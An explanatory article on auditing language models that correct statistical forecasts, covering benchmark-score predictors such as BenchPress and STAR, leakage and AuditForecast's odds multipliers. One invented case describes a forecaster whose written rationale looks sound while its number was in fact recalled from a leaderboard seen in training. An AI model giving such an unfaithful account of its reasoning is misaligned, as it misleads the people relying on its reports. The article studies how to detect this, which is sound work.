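# Auditing a language model's evidence and reasoning when it corrects a statistical estimate

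## What is being corrected and what an audit asks

Demand planners have long adjusted statistical estimates using what they know about the particular case. Language models now make some of these adjustments. The model receives the statistical estimate, gathers evidence, writes down its reasons and gives a new estimate. An audit of such a correction examines both the new estimate and the reasons. The clearest examples come from predicting benchmark scores, which are AI models' results on standard tests.

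### Why anyone predicts a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, usually from 0 to 100. Running one can be expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of a single run at up to $2,829 for GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, and about $9,500 for PaperBench, in which an agent has to replicate twenty research papers. For one leaderboard, running nine models once on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000. Eight runs of each, enough for a statistically credible result, would cost roughly $320,000.

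Developers also pay to run the same tests many times. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that a new model now comes out with scores on forty or more benchmarks, which its developers have already run repeatedly to compare intermediate versions. A rough forecast helps anyone who has to choose a model, or decide which tests are worth paying for, before the real scores exist.

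The forecast uses a table with one row per AI model and one column per benchmark. Each cell holds the model's score on that benchmark, or is blank if nobody has published one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered public scores for 188 models and 316 benchmarks and could fill only 7.6% of the cells. After they merged near-duplicates and dropped rows and columns with few entries, 84 models and 133 benchmarks remained, with 23.3% of the cells filled. The blanks are not randomly distributed. Well-known models have scores on well-known benchmarks, and one corner of the table is almost empty.

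### How a statistical method fills a cell

Suppose the mean of all known scores is 60. The target model, the AI model whose score we want to predict, averages 10 points above that. The benchmark is fairly easy, and models average 8 points higher on it than they do overall. The statistical method then predicts a score of 60 + 10 + 8 = 78. This is the baseline estimate, before any language model revises it.

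The same sum appears in work on film recommendations. *Mining of Massive Datasets*, by Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman, gives an example in which the mean rating is 3.7 stars. *The Sixth Sense* is rated 0.5 above the mean and a viewer called Joe rates films 0.2 below it, so Joe's estimated rating for that film is 4.0 stars.

Simple addition assumes that a model's strength is the same everywhere, so a model 10 points above average in general is 10 points above average at coding, at mathematics and at reading charts. To relax this, most methods add a fourth term:

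$$\text{baseline estimate} = \text{overall mean} + \text{model offset} + \text{benchmark offset} + \text{residual}$$

The residual usually comes from matrix factorization, which *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) explains with films. Each film gets a number on a few scales, such as serious to escapist, and each viewer gets a number for how much they like films at one end of each scale. Multiplying the two numbers on each scale and adding the products gives the residual. For benchmarks, with a single scale, a target model with the value 2 and a benchmark with the value −1.5 would have a residual of −3, which would lower the estimate of 78 to 75.

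The version of the algorithm in BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's predictor, calculates these values by holding the benchmarks' values fixed while it solves for the models' values, then doing the reverse, and repeating. It looks for values that closely reproduce the known scores, with a penalty on large values to discourage fitting noise. Using two values per model predicted hidden scores best. One follows general capability, and the other separates kinds of task, with long-context and coding benchmarks towards one end and competition mathematics and agentic search towards the other.

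BenchPress also corrects two faults in the plain sum. A model 25 points above average on a benchmark 20 points easier than average would get an impossible prediction of 105. BenchPress therefore converts each percentage score $s$ to $\log(s/(100-s))$, which has no ceiling, and converts the prediction back at the end. It also rescales every benchmark to the same mean and spread. Otherwise, publishing scores only on easy benchmarks would inflate a model's offset and make every prediction for it too high.

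Some newer methods use no explicit formula. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) applies a general table-filling network to benchmark scores. The network takes the partly filled table and outputs the missing entries without further training.

### Measuring the error

To test a predictor, researchers hide scores they already have and compare the predictions with them. The usual summary is the mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and truth with the sign ignored:

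$$\text{MAE} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_N}{N}$$

Here $d_1$ is the distance in points between the first prediction and its true score, $d_2$ is the same for the second, and $N$ is the number of predictions. If a method predicts 78, 64 and 50 where the true scores are 72, 66 and 49, its errors are 6, 2 and 1, and the mean absolute error is 3 points. The median absolute error, the middle value of the three, is 2. Zeng and Papailiopoulos prefer the median because a few very large misses would dominate the mean. BenchPress has a median absolute error of 4.6 points on scores hidden from it.

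Forecasts of events need another measure, because the forecast is a probability and the outcome is simply yes or no. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the two:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

The outcome $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better for both measures. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average would have done better that way.

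### What the table leaves out

Errors vary widely around the typical 4.6 points. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's tests, the error was about forty times larger for the hardest model to predict than for the easiest. Predictions got worse when they removed the models whose scores most resembled the target model's, and worse again when they hid more of the target model's own scores. For newly released models, with only older models in the table, the median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The baseline estimate is therefore weakest for new, unusual models with few published results, which are also the models people most want predictions for.

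The table contains only scores. A developer may have switched to a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which only part of the network is active for any given input, changed the training method, or added a lot of synthetic data. The offsets and residuals come from models built the old way, so they don't reflect these changes until the scores do. The problem is worse for a benchmark on which no model has yet been tested, because its column is empty. There is then no average from which to calculate that the benchmark is 8 points easier than the rest, so the sum in the example stops at 70.

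A language model can use much of the missing information because it is written down in technical reports, model cards (the documentation developers publish with a model) and benchmark descriptions. There is some evidence that outside knowledge helps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models on a benchmark and asked it for the target model's score. Its median error was 3.50 points when it could see the real names of the models and benchmarks, clearly better than BenchPress's 4.63. Hiding the names raised its error to 4.70, slightly worse than BenchPress.

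The names therefore reduced the error by about 1.2 points, but it is hard to tell how GPT-5.5 used them. It may have drawn on legitimate background knowledge, such as what the benchmark tests and how the developer's models usually perform. Or it may have recalled the score itself from its training data, perhaps from a leaderboard. That would be leakage, which occurs when a forecast is influenced by knowledge of the outcome that the forecaster should not have had or used. Both would lower the measured error, but only background knowledge would help with a score that nobody has yet published.

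### Prediction from a description alone

Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested whether a language model could predict a score directly from text, without the table. They collected 2,290 results that published papers reported for GPT-4 and GPT-4o on various datasets. For each result, a language model wrote a description of the task, the data, the scoring rule and the prompting method, leaving out the dataset's name and all results. The predictor then estimated the score, on a 0 to 100 scale, from the description and the name of the tested model.

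In one example, GPT-4.1 must pick the right type of solver for a differential equation. The predictor estimated 32% accuracy. Its reasons were that the equations had been made to look harder than they were, that this kind of disguise is known to hurt language models, and that GPT-4 had scored only about 49% on a well-known mathematics benchmark when given no worked examples. The actual accuracy was 21.7%. The reasons are sensible and point in the right direction, but they would support an estimate of 25% or 40% about as well as 32%.

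Park and colleagues checked for leakage and tried to prevent it. About two thirds of the results came from 2025 papers, published after the predicting models' training data ended, and GPT-5 did no worse on these (mean absolute error 14.6 points) than on the older ones (14.7). An audit of GPT-5's built-in web search showed that it had made roughly 70% of the papers containing the answers identifiable, so they replaced the built-in search with a tool that blocked those papers.

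They also compared GPT-5 with seven specialists in language processing and machine learning, six graduate students and one professor. Each specialist predicted 20 accuracy scores from the same descriptions, spending two to three minutes on each and looking nothing up. On these 140 scores, the mean absolute error was 13.6 points for GPT-5 and 19.6 for the specialists. Always guessing the average of the 140 true scores would have given an error of 21.7, only slightly worse than the specialists but much worse than GPT-5. Seven people is a small sample, though, and they worked quickly. Practised forecasters might do better.

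An error of 14 points is small enough to distinguish a benchmark on which a model will score 40 from one on which it will score 80, which is the use Park and colleagues had in mind for people designing new tests. It is far too coarse for choosing between 78 and 73. The error can't be compared directly with the BenchPress result, because the scores differ and one figure is a mean and the other a median. *STAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer comparison. On a single set of missing cells, prediction from descriptions was off by 16.6 points on average and a matrix factorization by 8.2.

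### The correction

A statistical method can produce a baseline estimate that a language model then revises, as in STAR. The language model in this role is the forecaster. Its correction is the final number minus the baseline estimate, so a forecaster that changes 78 to 73 has made a correction of −5.

A forecaster often justifies a correction by citing a reference model, which is a model that resembles the target model in some relevant way and already has a score on the benchmark. It might be the target model's predecessor or a competitor of about the same ability. If the predecessor scored 71, a baseline estimate of 78 implies a gain of 7 points in one generation, and it is reasonable to ask where the gain would come from. The forecaster's rationale is the evidence and reasoning it writes down.

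Once the true score is out, an auditor can calculate whether the correction helped. Moving from 78 to 73 reduces the error if the true score is below 75.5, the midpoint, and increases it if the score is above. But the score is being predicted because it isn't available yet, so an auditor often has to judge the correction without it.

### Three questions that need separate answers

An audit checks whether the final number is accurate, whether the cited evidence supports it, and whether the rationale is faithful. Support is the degree to which the evidence, if true, justifies the number. Faithfulness is the degree to which the rationale describes what actually produced the number. An estimate can pass one of these checks and fail another, as the three invented cases below show. Each starts from a baseline estimate of 78 on a benchmark about reading charts.

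A correction can reach the right number from irrelevant evidence. The forecaster lowers the estimate to 73 because the developer has raised its prices and the target model handles fewer languages than its predecessor. The true score is 73, but neither fact is relevant to how well the model reads charts. An auditor who checked only the estimate against the true score would approve the correction, and would have no reason to expect the next one to be as accurate.

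A correction can rest on sound evidence and still make an estimate worse. The forecaster lowers the estimate from 78 to 73 because the predecessor scored 71, three other models of similar ability scored between 70 and 74, and the technical report mentions no work on images. The true score is 84, because the developer had trained the model on a large collection of charts without disclosing it. The correction increased the error from 6 points to 11, but 73 was the better estimate given the available evidence. One such miss is weak evidence against the forecaster, but a series of estimates that were all too low would suggest that comparison with older models systematically underrates new ones.

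*The written reasons can support a number without having played any part in producing it.* The forecaster cites the same predecessor and the same three models, and again answers 73. This time the true score is also 73. However, the target model's result had appeared on a leaderboard in the forecaster's training data, and the forecaster would have answered 73 even with every cited score deleted from its input. An auditor could read the rationale line by line and find no fault, because the number is accurate and the evidence supports it. The problem would show up only if the auditor reran the forecaster without the evidence, or later, if the forecaster's past accuracy failed to carry over to a target model too new to have been on any leaderboard.

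## How STAR corrects a predicted score and explains the change

STAR first uses matrix factorization to fill the blank cell with a baseline estimate. A language model then compares the target model with related models, decides whether the estimate looks too high or too low, and gives a new number with an explanation. Wang and colleagues designed STAR for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and took the models' scores from OpenCompass, a public evaluation platform.

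### The score table and the profiles

The table covers 285 models and 28 benchmarks. About 6,000 known scores fill roughly three quarters of its cells, so it is much denser than the BenchPress table. The benchmarks cover areas such as general image understanding, chart reading, text recognition, mathematics with diagrams and Chinese culture. They range in size from 60 test items to more than 31,000.

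STAR also collects text about the models and benchmarks from Hugging Face model cards, research papers and Google search results. To guard against leakage, it accepts only material from no later than eight days after the target model's release and filters out benchmark scores. Without the date limit, a search could return a leaderboard that already lists the score STAR is trying to predict. The filter is needed because model cards often include benchmark results.

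An embedding model called BGE-M3 first converts the collected text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The statistical stage uses these lists as profiles of the models and benchmarks, together with the scores. In the second stage, the language model reads the collected text itself as evidence.

### From profiles to a baseline estimate

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?*, had already applied probabilistic matrix factorization to 108 vision-language models and 176 datasets. STAR extends their method. As in the film example, the prediction multiplies a model's values $u$ by a benchmark's values $v$ and adds the products:

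$$\text{predicted score} = u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_Dv_D$$

The method is probabilistic because it uses many plausible sets of values rather than one best set. It starts by assuming that every value is probably near zero, then uses the known scores to revise that assumption. A sampling algorithm draws sets of values that are plausible given those scores, and STAR draws 100 of them. Each set gives a prediction for the blank cell. The mean of these predictions is the baseline estimate, and their standard deviation measures its uncertainty.

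Suppose four draws give 76, 79, 77 and 80. The baseline estimate is their average, 78, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. Draws of 60, 96, 70 and 86 also average 78, but their standard deviation is about 14, so the second estimate is much less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found that this uncertainty correlates with the actual error, and they used it to choose which model and dataset to test next.

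The method is less accurate for new models. If a model has almost no known scores, its values stay near zero, so its predictions stay close to the average. When Zhao and colleagues hid 95% of their table, the factorization predicted accuracy scores less well than a plain average of the model's mean, the dataset's mean and the overall mean. Its root mean square error, a measure that penalizes large misses heavily, was 22.8 points, compared with 19.1 for the plain average.

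Constrained probabilistic matrix factorization, the version in STAR, uses the profiles to deal with this. In the form that Zhao and colleagues give, a model's values become

$$u' = u + hY$$

where $h$ is the model's profile and $Y$ is a set of weights learned from all the models together. A new model's own values $u$ may still be near zero, but $hY$ usually isn't. If models with a certain image encoder have done well at chart reading, a new model with the same encoder will start with a higher estimate on chart benchmarks. Their profiles listed the number of parameters, the type of image encoder and the model family. With 95% of the table hidden, adding profiles to a version that handled several scoring metrics at once reduced the error from 22.3 to 18.8 points. STAR puts its text-based profiles in the same role. The result, called the text-augmented baseline from here on, is the number that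 the language model corrects.

### Three calls to a language model

Expectation Violation Theory inspired the second stage. The communication researcher Judee Burgoon proposed it in the late 1970s to explain how people react when someone behaves unexpectedly, for instance by standing too close. It holds that the reaction depends on whether the surprise is welcome and how people regard whoever caused it. In STAR, the baseline estimate is the expectation, and evidence about related models may contradict it. The theory has no formula for calculating a correction, so citing it doesn't support any particular one.

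The forecaster, GPT-5.1 in the main experiments, makes three calls for each prediction. One is a family analysis, which looks at how scores have changed within the target model's series. A family reference is a model from that series with a known score on the benchmark, usually the target model's predecessor. Wang and colleagues give the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on CCBench, a test of Chinese cultural knowledge. Its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored 54.1. The forecaster reasoned that the step from 3.5 to 3.7 suggested a minor improvement, and that Anthropic's models had only a limited advantage on Chinese cultural tests. STAR predicted 54.94 and missed the true score by 0.16.

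Another call makes a cross-model comparison between the target model and its peers, which are reference models of similar size or measured ability from any series. STAR looks for peers among models that the statistical stage ranks close to the target. This is somewhat circular, because a baseline that overrates the target may also match it with peers that are too strong.

Comparisons with similar models from other developers matter most when a model has no predecessor. AKI-4B, for example, was Sony's first vision-language model. To predict its score on an English-language test of general image understanding, STAR compared it with MiniCPM-V-2, which uses the same image encoder, and raised the estimate from 66.53 to 68.53. The corrected estimate was off by 0.27 points.

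The aggregation call combines the evidence into a final number and writes the explanation. The number follows a simple formula:

$$\text{final estimate} = \text{baseline estimate} + w \times \text{adjustment}$$

Here $w$ is the confidence weight, between 0 and 1. With a baseline estimate of 78, a proposed adjustment of −10 and a weight of 0.5, the correction is −5 and the final estimate is 73. An adjustment of −5 at full weight would also give 73. Wang and colleagues call this step credibility-aware aggregation. They intend credible evidence to move the estimate further than weak evidence.

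Each call to the language model takes roughly 800 to 1,200 tokens (word fragments) as input and produces 150 to 250, so the explanation is about a paragraph long. A prediction takes 6 to 12 seconds and costs one or two cents. Predicting scores for ten new models on all 28 benchmarks would cost about $3 to $5.

Wang and colleagues suggest running the three calls (family analysis, cross-model comparison and aggregation) in parallel to save time. This would undermine the explanation, because the aggregation call would start before the other two had produced any output for it to use. Anyone auditing a STAR prediction therefore needs to know the order in which the calls ran.

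### Accuracy on newer models

For the main test, Wang and colleagues split the models by release date. The 91 models released from January 2025 onwards were the targets, and the older models kept all their scores. In the hardest setting, they hid 95% of the target models' scores, which by their count left an average of 1.4 known scores per model. They then had each method predict the 1,488 hidden scores. They repeated the test with smaller shares hidden. The last four columns give the mean absolute error in points.

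| Scores hidden | Known scores per newer model | Matrix factorization | Text-augmented baseline | STAR | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16.8 | 5.03 | 4.33 | 3.98 | 16.43 |
| 60% | 11.2 | 5.33 | 4.61 | 4.34 | 16.72 |
| 80% | 5.6 | 6.81 | 5.36 | 4.92 | 16.63 |
| 95% | 1.4 | 8.18 | 6.47 | 5.69 | 16.55 |

STAR had the lowest error in every row. The difference in error between the text-augmented baseline and STAR shows the effect of the language model's correction. The correction reduced error by about a third of a point when each newer model had 17 known scores, and by 0.78 points when each had one or two. This fits the earlier finding that baseline estimates are weakest for models with few published results, where outside evidence can help most.

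In the bottom row, STAR improves on plain matrix factorization by 2.49 points. The text features account for 1.71 of those points, and the forecaster's later correction accounts for the other 0.78, a bit under a third. However, in the experiment that adds STAR's components one at a time, Wang and colleagues report an error of 7.18 for plain matrix factorization instead of 8.18. With that figure, the correction's share rises to about half. The correction's 0.78 points, which are the part that matters for an audit of corrections, are the same either way.

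Wang and colleagues report that STAR achieves a 14.46% gain "over the strongest statistical method", measured by a total score that subtracts the average error from an average of ranking measures. That figure compares STAR's total of 67.10 with 58.62 for matrix factorization. A regression method scored higher than matrix factorization, at 60.11, and STAR's gain over it is 11.6%.

The language model alone had an error of 16.55, worse than the 13.01 from guessing the overall mean for every cell. But it was working from descriptions, as in Park and colleagues, without a table of scores. GPT-5.5 nearly matched BenchPress without names when Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave it the scores of five models whose results closely tracked the target model's on shared benchmarks. A version with web search also did much better in the STAR experiments, with an error of 7.93 at the 40% setting. The 16.55 measures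 prediction with very little evidence and should not be read as a limit on what language models can do with scores.

The date limit on retrieval doesn't prevent the forecaster from remembering any hidden scores it saw in training, but a comparison of forecasters gives some reassurance. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the error rose only from 5.69 to 5.74. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, before any of the 91 target models, so it can't have seen their results in training. With Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the error was 6.38, barely better than the uncorrected baseline's 6.47, so most of the correction's value disappears when the same procedure uses a weak forecaster.

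### New architectures and unseen benchmarks

Wang and colleagues also tested target models unlike any others in the table. In one test, they removed all the scores of the ten mixture-of-experts models. The mean absolute error on these models was 8.61 points for plain matrix factorization, 9.55 for the text-augmented baseline, and 7.69 for STAR. They think the baseline did worse because its text features had picked up patterns from dense models, which use the whole network for every input, and these patterns did not apply to the new design.

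The correction reduced error by 1.86 points here, more than twice the reduction in the main test. But this test covered only ten models and 167 scores, so one or two models could account for much of the difference. Plain matrix factorization was still slightly better than STAR on one of the three ranking measures.

The correction helped less with 30 models trained on human preferences (error fell from 7.94 to 7.33) and with the 20 highest-scoring models (from 8.93 to 7.79). In both tests, the text features had already removed more error than the correction did.

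The differences are far larger for benchmarks with no scores at all:

| Hidden benchmarks | Matrix factorization | Text-augmented baseline | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 39.94 | 44.55 | 11.31 |
| Text recognition and charts | 44.55 | 38.44 | 19.41 |
| Chinese language and culture | 38.91 | 36.44 | 12.07 |

These are also mean absolute errors. An average miss of 40 points on a 100-point scale suggests that the factorization had no data on which to base its estimates, as one would expect from an empty column. Zhao and colleagues list new datasets without any scores among the limitations of their method. Almost any sensible guess would beat the factorization here. Guessing the overall mean missed by 13 points in the main test, but Wang and colleagues don't report how that guess would do on the unseen benchmarks. STAR's error of 11.31 on mathematics is far below the factorization's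 44.55, but it might be only a small improvement on a naive guess.

For text recognition and Chinese, the text-augmented baseline already ranked the models about as well as STAR did, but its estimates were at the wrong overall level. So the forecaster mostly improved the estimate of how hard the benchmark was. In mathematics, it also improved the ranking.

Leakage is harder to rule out in these tests. The hidden scores covered all 285 models, including many released well before 2025, and the mathematics benchmark, MathVista, was already well known. Some of those scores could have been in a forecaster's training data. The comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't help rule this out, because its training data could also have included many of the older scores.

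### What each kind of evidence adds

An ablation removes or adds parts of a system to measure how much each contributes. Wang and colleagues started from the text-augmented baseline, with 95% of the newer models' scores hidden, and added the parts of the second stage one at a time. Their main measure is the average of the mean absolute error and the root mean square error. For the errors of 6, 2 and 1 in the earlier example, the mean absolute error is 3, the root mean square error is 3.7 and the average of the two is 3.35.

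| Version | Average of the two errors | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Text-augmented baseline | 8.21 | 6.47 |
| With direct adjustment by the language model | 8.00 | 6.31 |
| With family evidence added | 7.77 | 6.12 |
| With peers added | 7.54 | 5.92 |
| With written reasoning added (full STAR) | 7.22 | 5.69 |

Direct adjustment, in which the forecaster changes the number without any organized comparison, accounts for about a fifth of the total improvement. The family evidence and the peers each add slightly more, and the largest gain comes from having the forecaster write out its reasoning before it answers. Over the whole sequence, the root mean square error fell by 1.20 points and the mean absolute error by 0.78, so the second stage was particularly effective at reducing large errors.

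The overall gain of 3.05 on the total score is much more certain than the gains from the four individual steps, which were 0.21, 0.79, 0.97 and 1.08. STAR's total score varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.8, so the first gain is smaller than the variation between runs and the other three are about as large. Wang and colleagues give no spread for the intermediate versions. Each step's gain also depends on the order in which the steps were added. If peers and family references carry some of the same information, the gain from it will count toward whichever was added first.

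A separate ablation varied the sources of the retrieved text. The average error was 7.22 with all three sources, and rose to 7.57 without Hugging Face, 7.44 without the research papers and 7.35 without Google. With Google alone, it was 8.22, practically the same as with no correction. Wang and colleagues attribute Hugging Face's value to its details of architecture and training and its community evaluations. These evaluations are similar to what the score filter is supposed to remove, so the result depends partly on how well that filter works.

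Without retrieval, the error was 8.64, higher than the uncorrected baseline's 8.21. Wang and colleagues conclude that a language model reasoning without evidence adds noise. This is plausible, because a model told to compare families and peers but given no documents about them may fill the gaps from memory.

However, the baseline's text features also come from retrieval, and it is unclear whether the version without retrieval kept them. If it did, the forecaster made a baseline of 8.21 worse. Otherwise, theforecaster started from plain matrix factorization, at 9.00 in this set of experiments, and improved it by 0.36 even without evidence. Rerunning the test with the baseline held fixed would show whether unsupported corrections help or hurt.

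### What the explanations rest on

All of these experiments measure accuracy. To support their claim that STAR's explanations are traceable, Wang and colleagues rely on five worked cases that they selected. Three are successes, including a large downward correction for InternVL3-78B, and two are failures, Emu3_chat and AKI-4B on the Chinese culture test. The successes are far from typical, with errors of 0.15, 0.16 and 0.27 points against STAR's average of 5.69.

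Errors this small are partly due to luck. CCBench has 510 questions, so the 0.16-point error on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score amounts to less than one question. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running the same model again with identical prompts can change a benchmark score by 1 to 3 points. The forecaster's reasons for the Claude 3.7 Sonnet prediction, a minor version step and a limited advantage in Chinese culture, would have supported 56 about as well as 54.94.

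A reader can use the cases to judge whether the evidence supports a correction, by checking whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.1 and considering how much a new version usually gains. STAR's experiments don't test whether the explanations are faithful. Wang and colleagues did not delete the predecessor's score from an individual prediction to see whether the answer changed. The ablations come closest to such a test. Adding family evidence to every prediction lowered the average error, so it must have changed some predictions. It may have left others unchanged, including some whose explanations cite a predecessor as the reason for the change.

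## What the record of a correction must contain

A rationale is checkable when a second person can recompute the final number from what the forecaster wrote down. In the chart-reading example, the forecaster cited the predecessor and three similar models when it lowered 78 to 73, but it didn't record how much each counted. For the 73 to be checkable, the forecaster must attach a quantity to each consideration and combine the quantities by a fixed rule. In STAR, Wang and colleagues fix only the last step, which multiplies an adjustment by a confidence weight. The forecaster picks both numbers and explains them in free prose.

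Well-reasoned prose is a weak guide to accuracy. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used language models to look for sixty patterns of reasoning in written explanations from forecasting tournaments. A score combining these patterns predicted accuracy better than older methods of text analysis, but its correlation with the accuracy of individual forecasts was only 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation.

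### Four forecasts of one share price

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems' forecasts of whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The systems found much the same evidence, including a last close of about $298, recent trading above $300 and strong earnings. Two OpenAI research agents put the probability at 75% and 45%, and an open-source agent running GPT-5.4 put it at 43%. AuditForecast, which the paper proposes, also ran on GPT-5.4 and put it at 19%. The shares did not close above $300, but one question chosen by AuditForecast's designers is weak evidence of which system is more accurate.

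The 45% report lists five points in favour and three against, and describes the question as essentially a coin toss, leaning slightly towards no. Its only checkable calculation assumes that daily price changes have a standard deviation of about 1%, and concludes that a rise of 0.7% or more has a 30–40% chance. If the changes are normally distributed, the chance is about 24%. The report then arrives at 45% without giving the size of any step in between.

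### AuditForecast: one multiplier for each piece of evidence

AuditForecast begins with a baseline estimate, called the base probability. If a quantitative model suits the question, the forecaster must choose the model before searching for its inputs and running the calculation in code. The forecaster then looks for relevant developments that the model leaves out, which Cao and colleagues call factors. Each factor gets a multiplier, which is above 1 if the factor favours the event and below 1 if it counts against it.

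The multipliers apply to odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

$$o_0 = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}, \qquad o = o_0 \times m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_n, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

Here $p_0$ is the base probability, $m_1$ to $m_n$ are the multipliers and $p$ is the final probability. A base probability of 0.30 gives odds of 0.30/0.70 = 0.429. Multipliers of 1.5 and 0.8 change the odds to 0.429 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.514, so the final probability is 0.514/1.514, or about 0.34.

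This rule comes from Bayes' theorem. In theory, a multiplier is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't. Evidence that precedes 60% of successes and 40% of failures has a multiplier of 1.5. In practice, the forecaster estimates the multiplier by judgement. Working in odds keeps the final probability between 0 and 1, much as BenchPress's conversion keeps predicted scores below 100.

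Multiplying the factors is valid only if they are independent given the outcome. If two news stories report the same strong sales figures and the forecaster enters each at 1.5, a base probability of 0.30 rises to 0.49 instead of the 0.39 that a single entry would give. AuditForecast therefore includes an independence check, in which the forecaster merges or drops factors with a common cause. To prevent another kind of double counting, it also includes a scope check, in which the forecaster must explain for every factor why the base probability doesn't already include it.

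In the Apple report, the base probability is 0.236, calculated from a starting price of $296.71, a daily volatility of 1.53% and an assumption that the price has no tendency to rise or fall. The correction multiplies the odds by factors for weak stock-index futures (0.85), repeated failures to stay above $300 (0.78) and good company results (1.12). This lowers the odds from 0.308 to 0.229, which is a probability of 0.19.

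A reader can also dispute a single entry and see how much the answer changes. The starting price was an overnight quote, already below the previous close of $297.84, so it probably reflected some of the market's weakness. Removing the futures factor for that reason raises the answer from 19% to 21%. A reader of the 45% report could raise the same kind of objection but couldn't work out its effect.

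### Recomputing the published reports

Cao and colleagues also print full reports on a baseball game and the weekly streams of the singer Olivia Dean. The multiplication is right in all three reports, but the base probability can be reproduced only in the Apple report.

For the baseball game, the forecaster compared the win rates of the Seattle Mariners (0.423) and the St. Louis Cardinals (0.583). The report's formula gives Seattle a 0.34 chance of winning, but the report uses 0.47 because the forecaster had moved both win rates towards 0.5 to account for the young season. The forecaster did not record how far. Starting from 0.34, the same two multipliers would give a final probability of 0.43 instead of 0.56, making Seattle the underdog. Seattle won, so 0.56 was the more accurate forecast, although nobody can check the adjustment behind it.

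In the streaming report, the forecaster estimated about 149 million weekly plays on Spotify and assumed that the worldwide total is usually 1.45 to 1.55 times as high. Even the low end of that range gives a worldwide total of 216 million, above the question's threshold of 206 million, yet the base probability is only 0.72. The report mentions "moderate variance" around the ratio but gives no figure for it.

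A structured format alone doesn't solve the problem either. Cao and colleagues tested a looser version in which the forecaster listed its evidence with weights and chose its own way to combine them. The forecaster nearly always started from 0.5 and added or subtracted the weights, as in 0.50 − 0.13 = 0.37. Anyone can check that sum, but the forecaster had no reason for starting at 0.5. With GPT-5.4, the looser version also had worse Brier scores across 149 questions (0.124 against 0.115 on one market, and 0.160 against 0.146 on the other).

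### Accuracy and the effect of the checks

The main test used questions that resolved in April and May 2026, within a week of each forecast. The answers did not exist when the forecasters ran, so they could not have leaked from training data. Most questions came from Polymarket and Kalshi, prediction markets where the price of a contract implies a probability. The plain search agent in this table alternates between searching and reasoning, then states a probability. The figures are Brier scores, so lower is better.

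| Language model | Market | Plain search agent | Market price | AuditForecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Polymarket | 0.1342 | 0.1494 | 0.1225 |
| GPT-5.4 | Kalshi | 0.1028 | 0.1060 | 0.0870 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Polymarket | 0.1387 | 0.1494 | 0.1270 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Kalshi | 0.1280 | 0.1060 | 0.1074 |
| Gemini-3-flash | Polymarket | 0.1603 | 0.1617 | 0.1420 |
| Gemini-3-flash | Kalshi | 0.1699 | 0.1166 | 0.1284 |

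AuditForecast beat the plain search agent in every row. It also beat the market price on Polymarket, but on Kalshi it did so only with GPT-5.4. The other two models did worse than the Kalshi price because of entertainment questions, but better on finance and sports, where standard quantitative models are easier to find.

Much of the accuracy comes from the base probability. On 369 Polymarket questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.0980, and the multipliers improved the score to 0.0938. Two specialized time-series models scored about 0.124.

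Cao and colleagues then tested the method with parts removed or replaced, using GPT-5.4 on 37 events. The full method scored 0.0764. Without the scope check it scored 0.0817, and without the independence check 0.0824. Letting the forecaster weigh the factors in prose gave 0.0815, and adding and subtracting probabilities gave 0.0807. Every change made the score worse, but 37 events is very few. Moving a single forecast from 30% to 50% on an event that didn't happen would raise the average by 0.0043, which equals the gap between the full method and adding and subtracting probabilities.

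There is more direct evidence that the independence check reduces double counting. In the 43% of events where the check led to factors being merged, the forecaster kept an average of 1.1 factors with the check and 2.6 without it. Two stronger language models, acting as judges, found double counting in 5.8% and 8.7% of cases with the check, and both found it in 12.7% of cases without the check.

### An audit of the multipliers

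Because each factor has its own multiplier, Cao and colleagues could check the factors one by one after the events, which they did for GPT-5.4's share-price forecasts. A language-model judge searched the web to reconstruct what had happened, then rated 73% of the multipliers right in direction and 66% well calibrated in size. Where the size was wrong, the forecaster had overstated the factor much more often than understated it.

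These percentages are hard to interpret because the judge had access to the outcome. Suppose an event has even odds and the forecaster finds evidence that justifies a multiplier of exactly 1.12. The event then has a 53% chance of happening, so a judge that went only by outcomes would call the correct multiplier wrong 47% of the time. The judge's task was to assess each factor's own effect, but that is difficult to separate from a known outcome, so some of the 73% may be hindsight.

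*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In one of its examples, two model judges confirmed that a database migration had copied all 200 rows, but one of them, which had also received a false warning supposedly from an expert, judged the migration a failure. Although the outcome in AuditForecast's audit was true, it could sway a judge similarly.

The judge also looked for drivers that the forecaster had left out. The forecaster had captured 74% of the drivers it could have known about. On 22 April 2026, news of a ceasefire with Iran drove a broad market rally. The forecaster often mentioned the news in its search summary, but made it a factor in only about half of that day's forecasts. An auditor can spot this kind of omission only if the record includes the evidence the forecaster found but didn't use.

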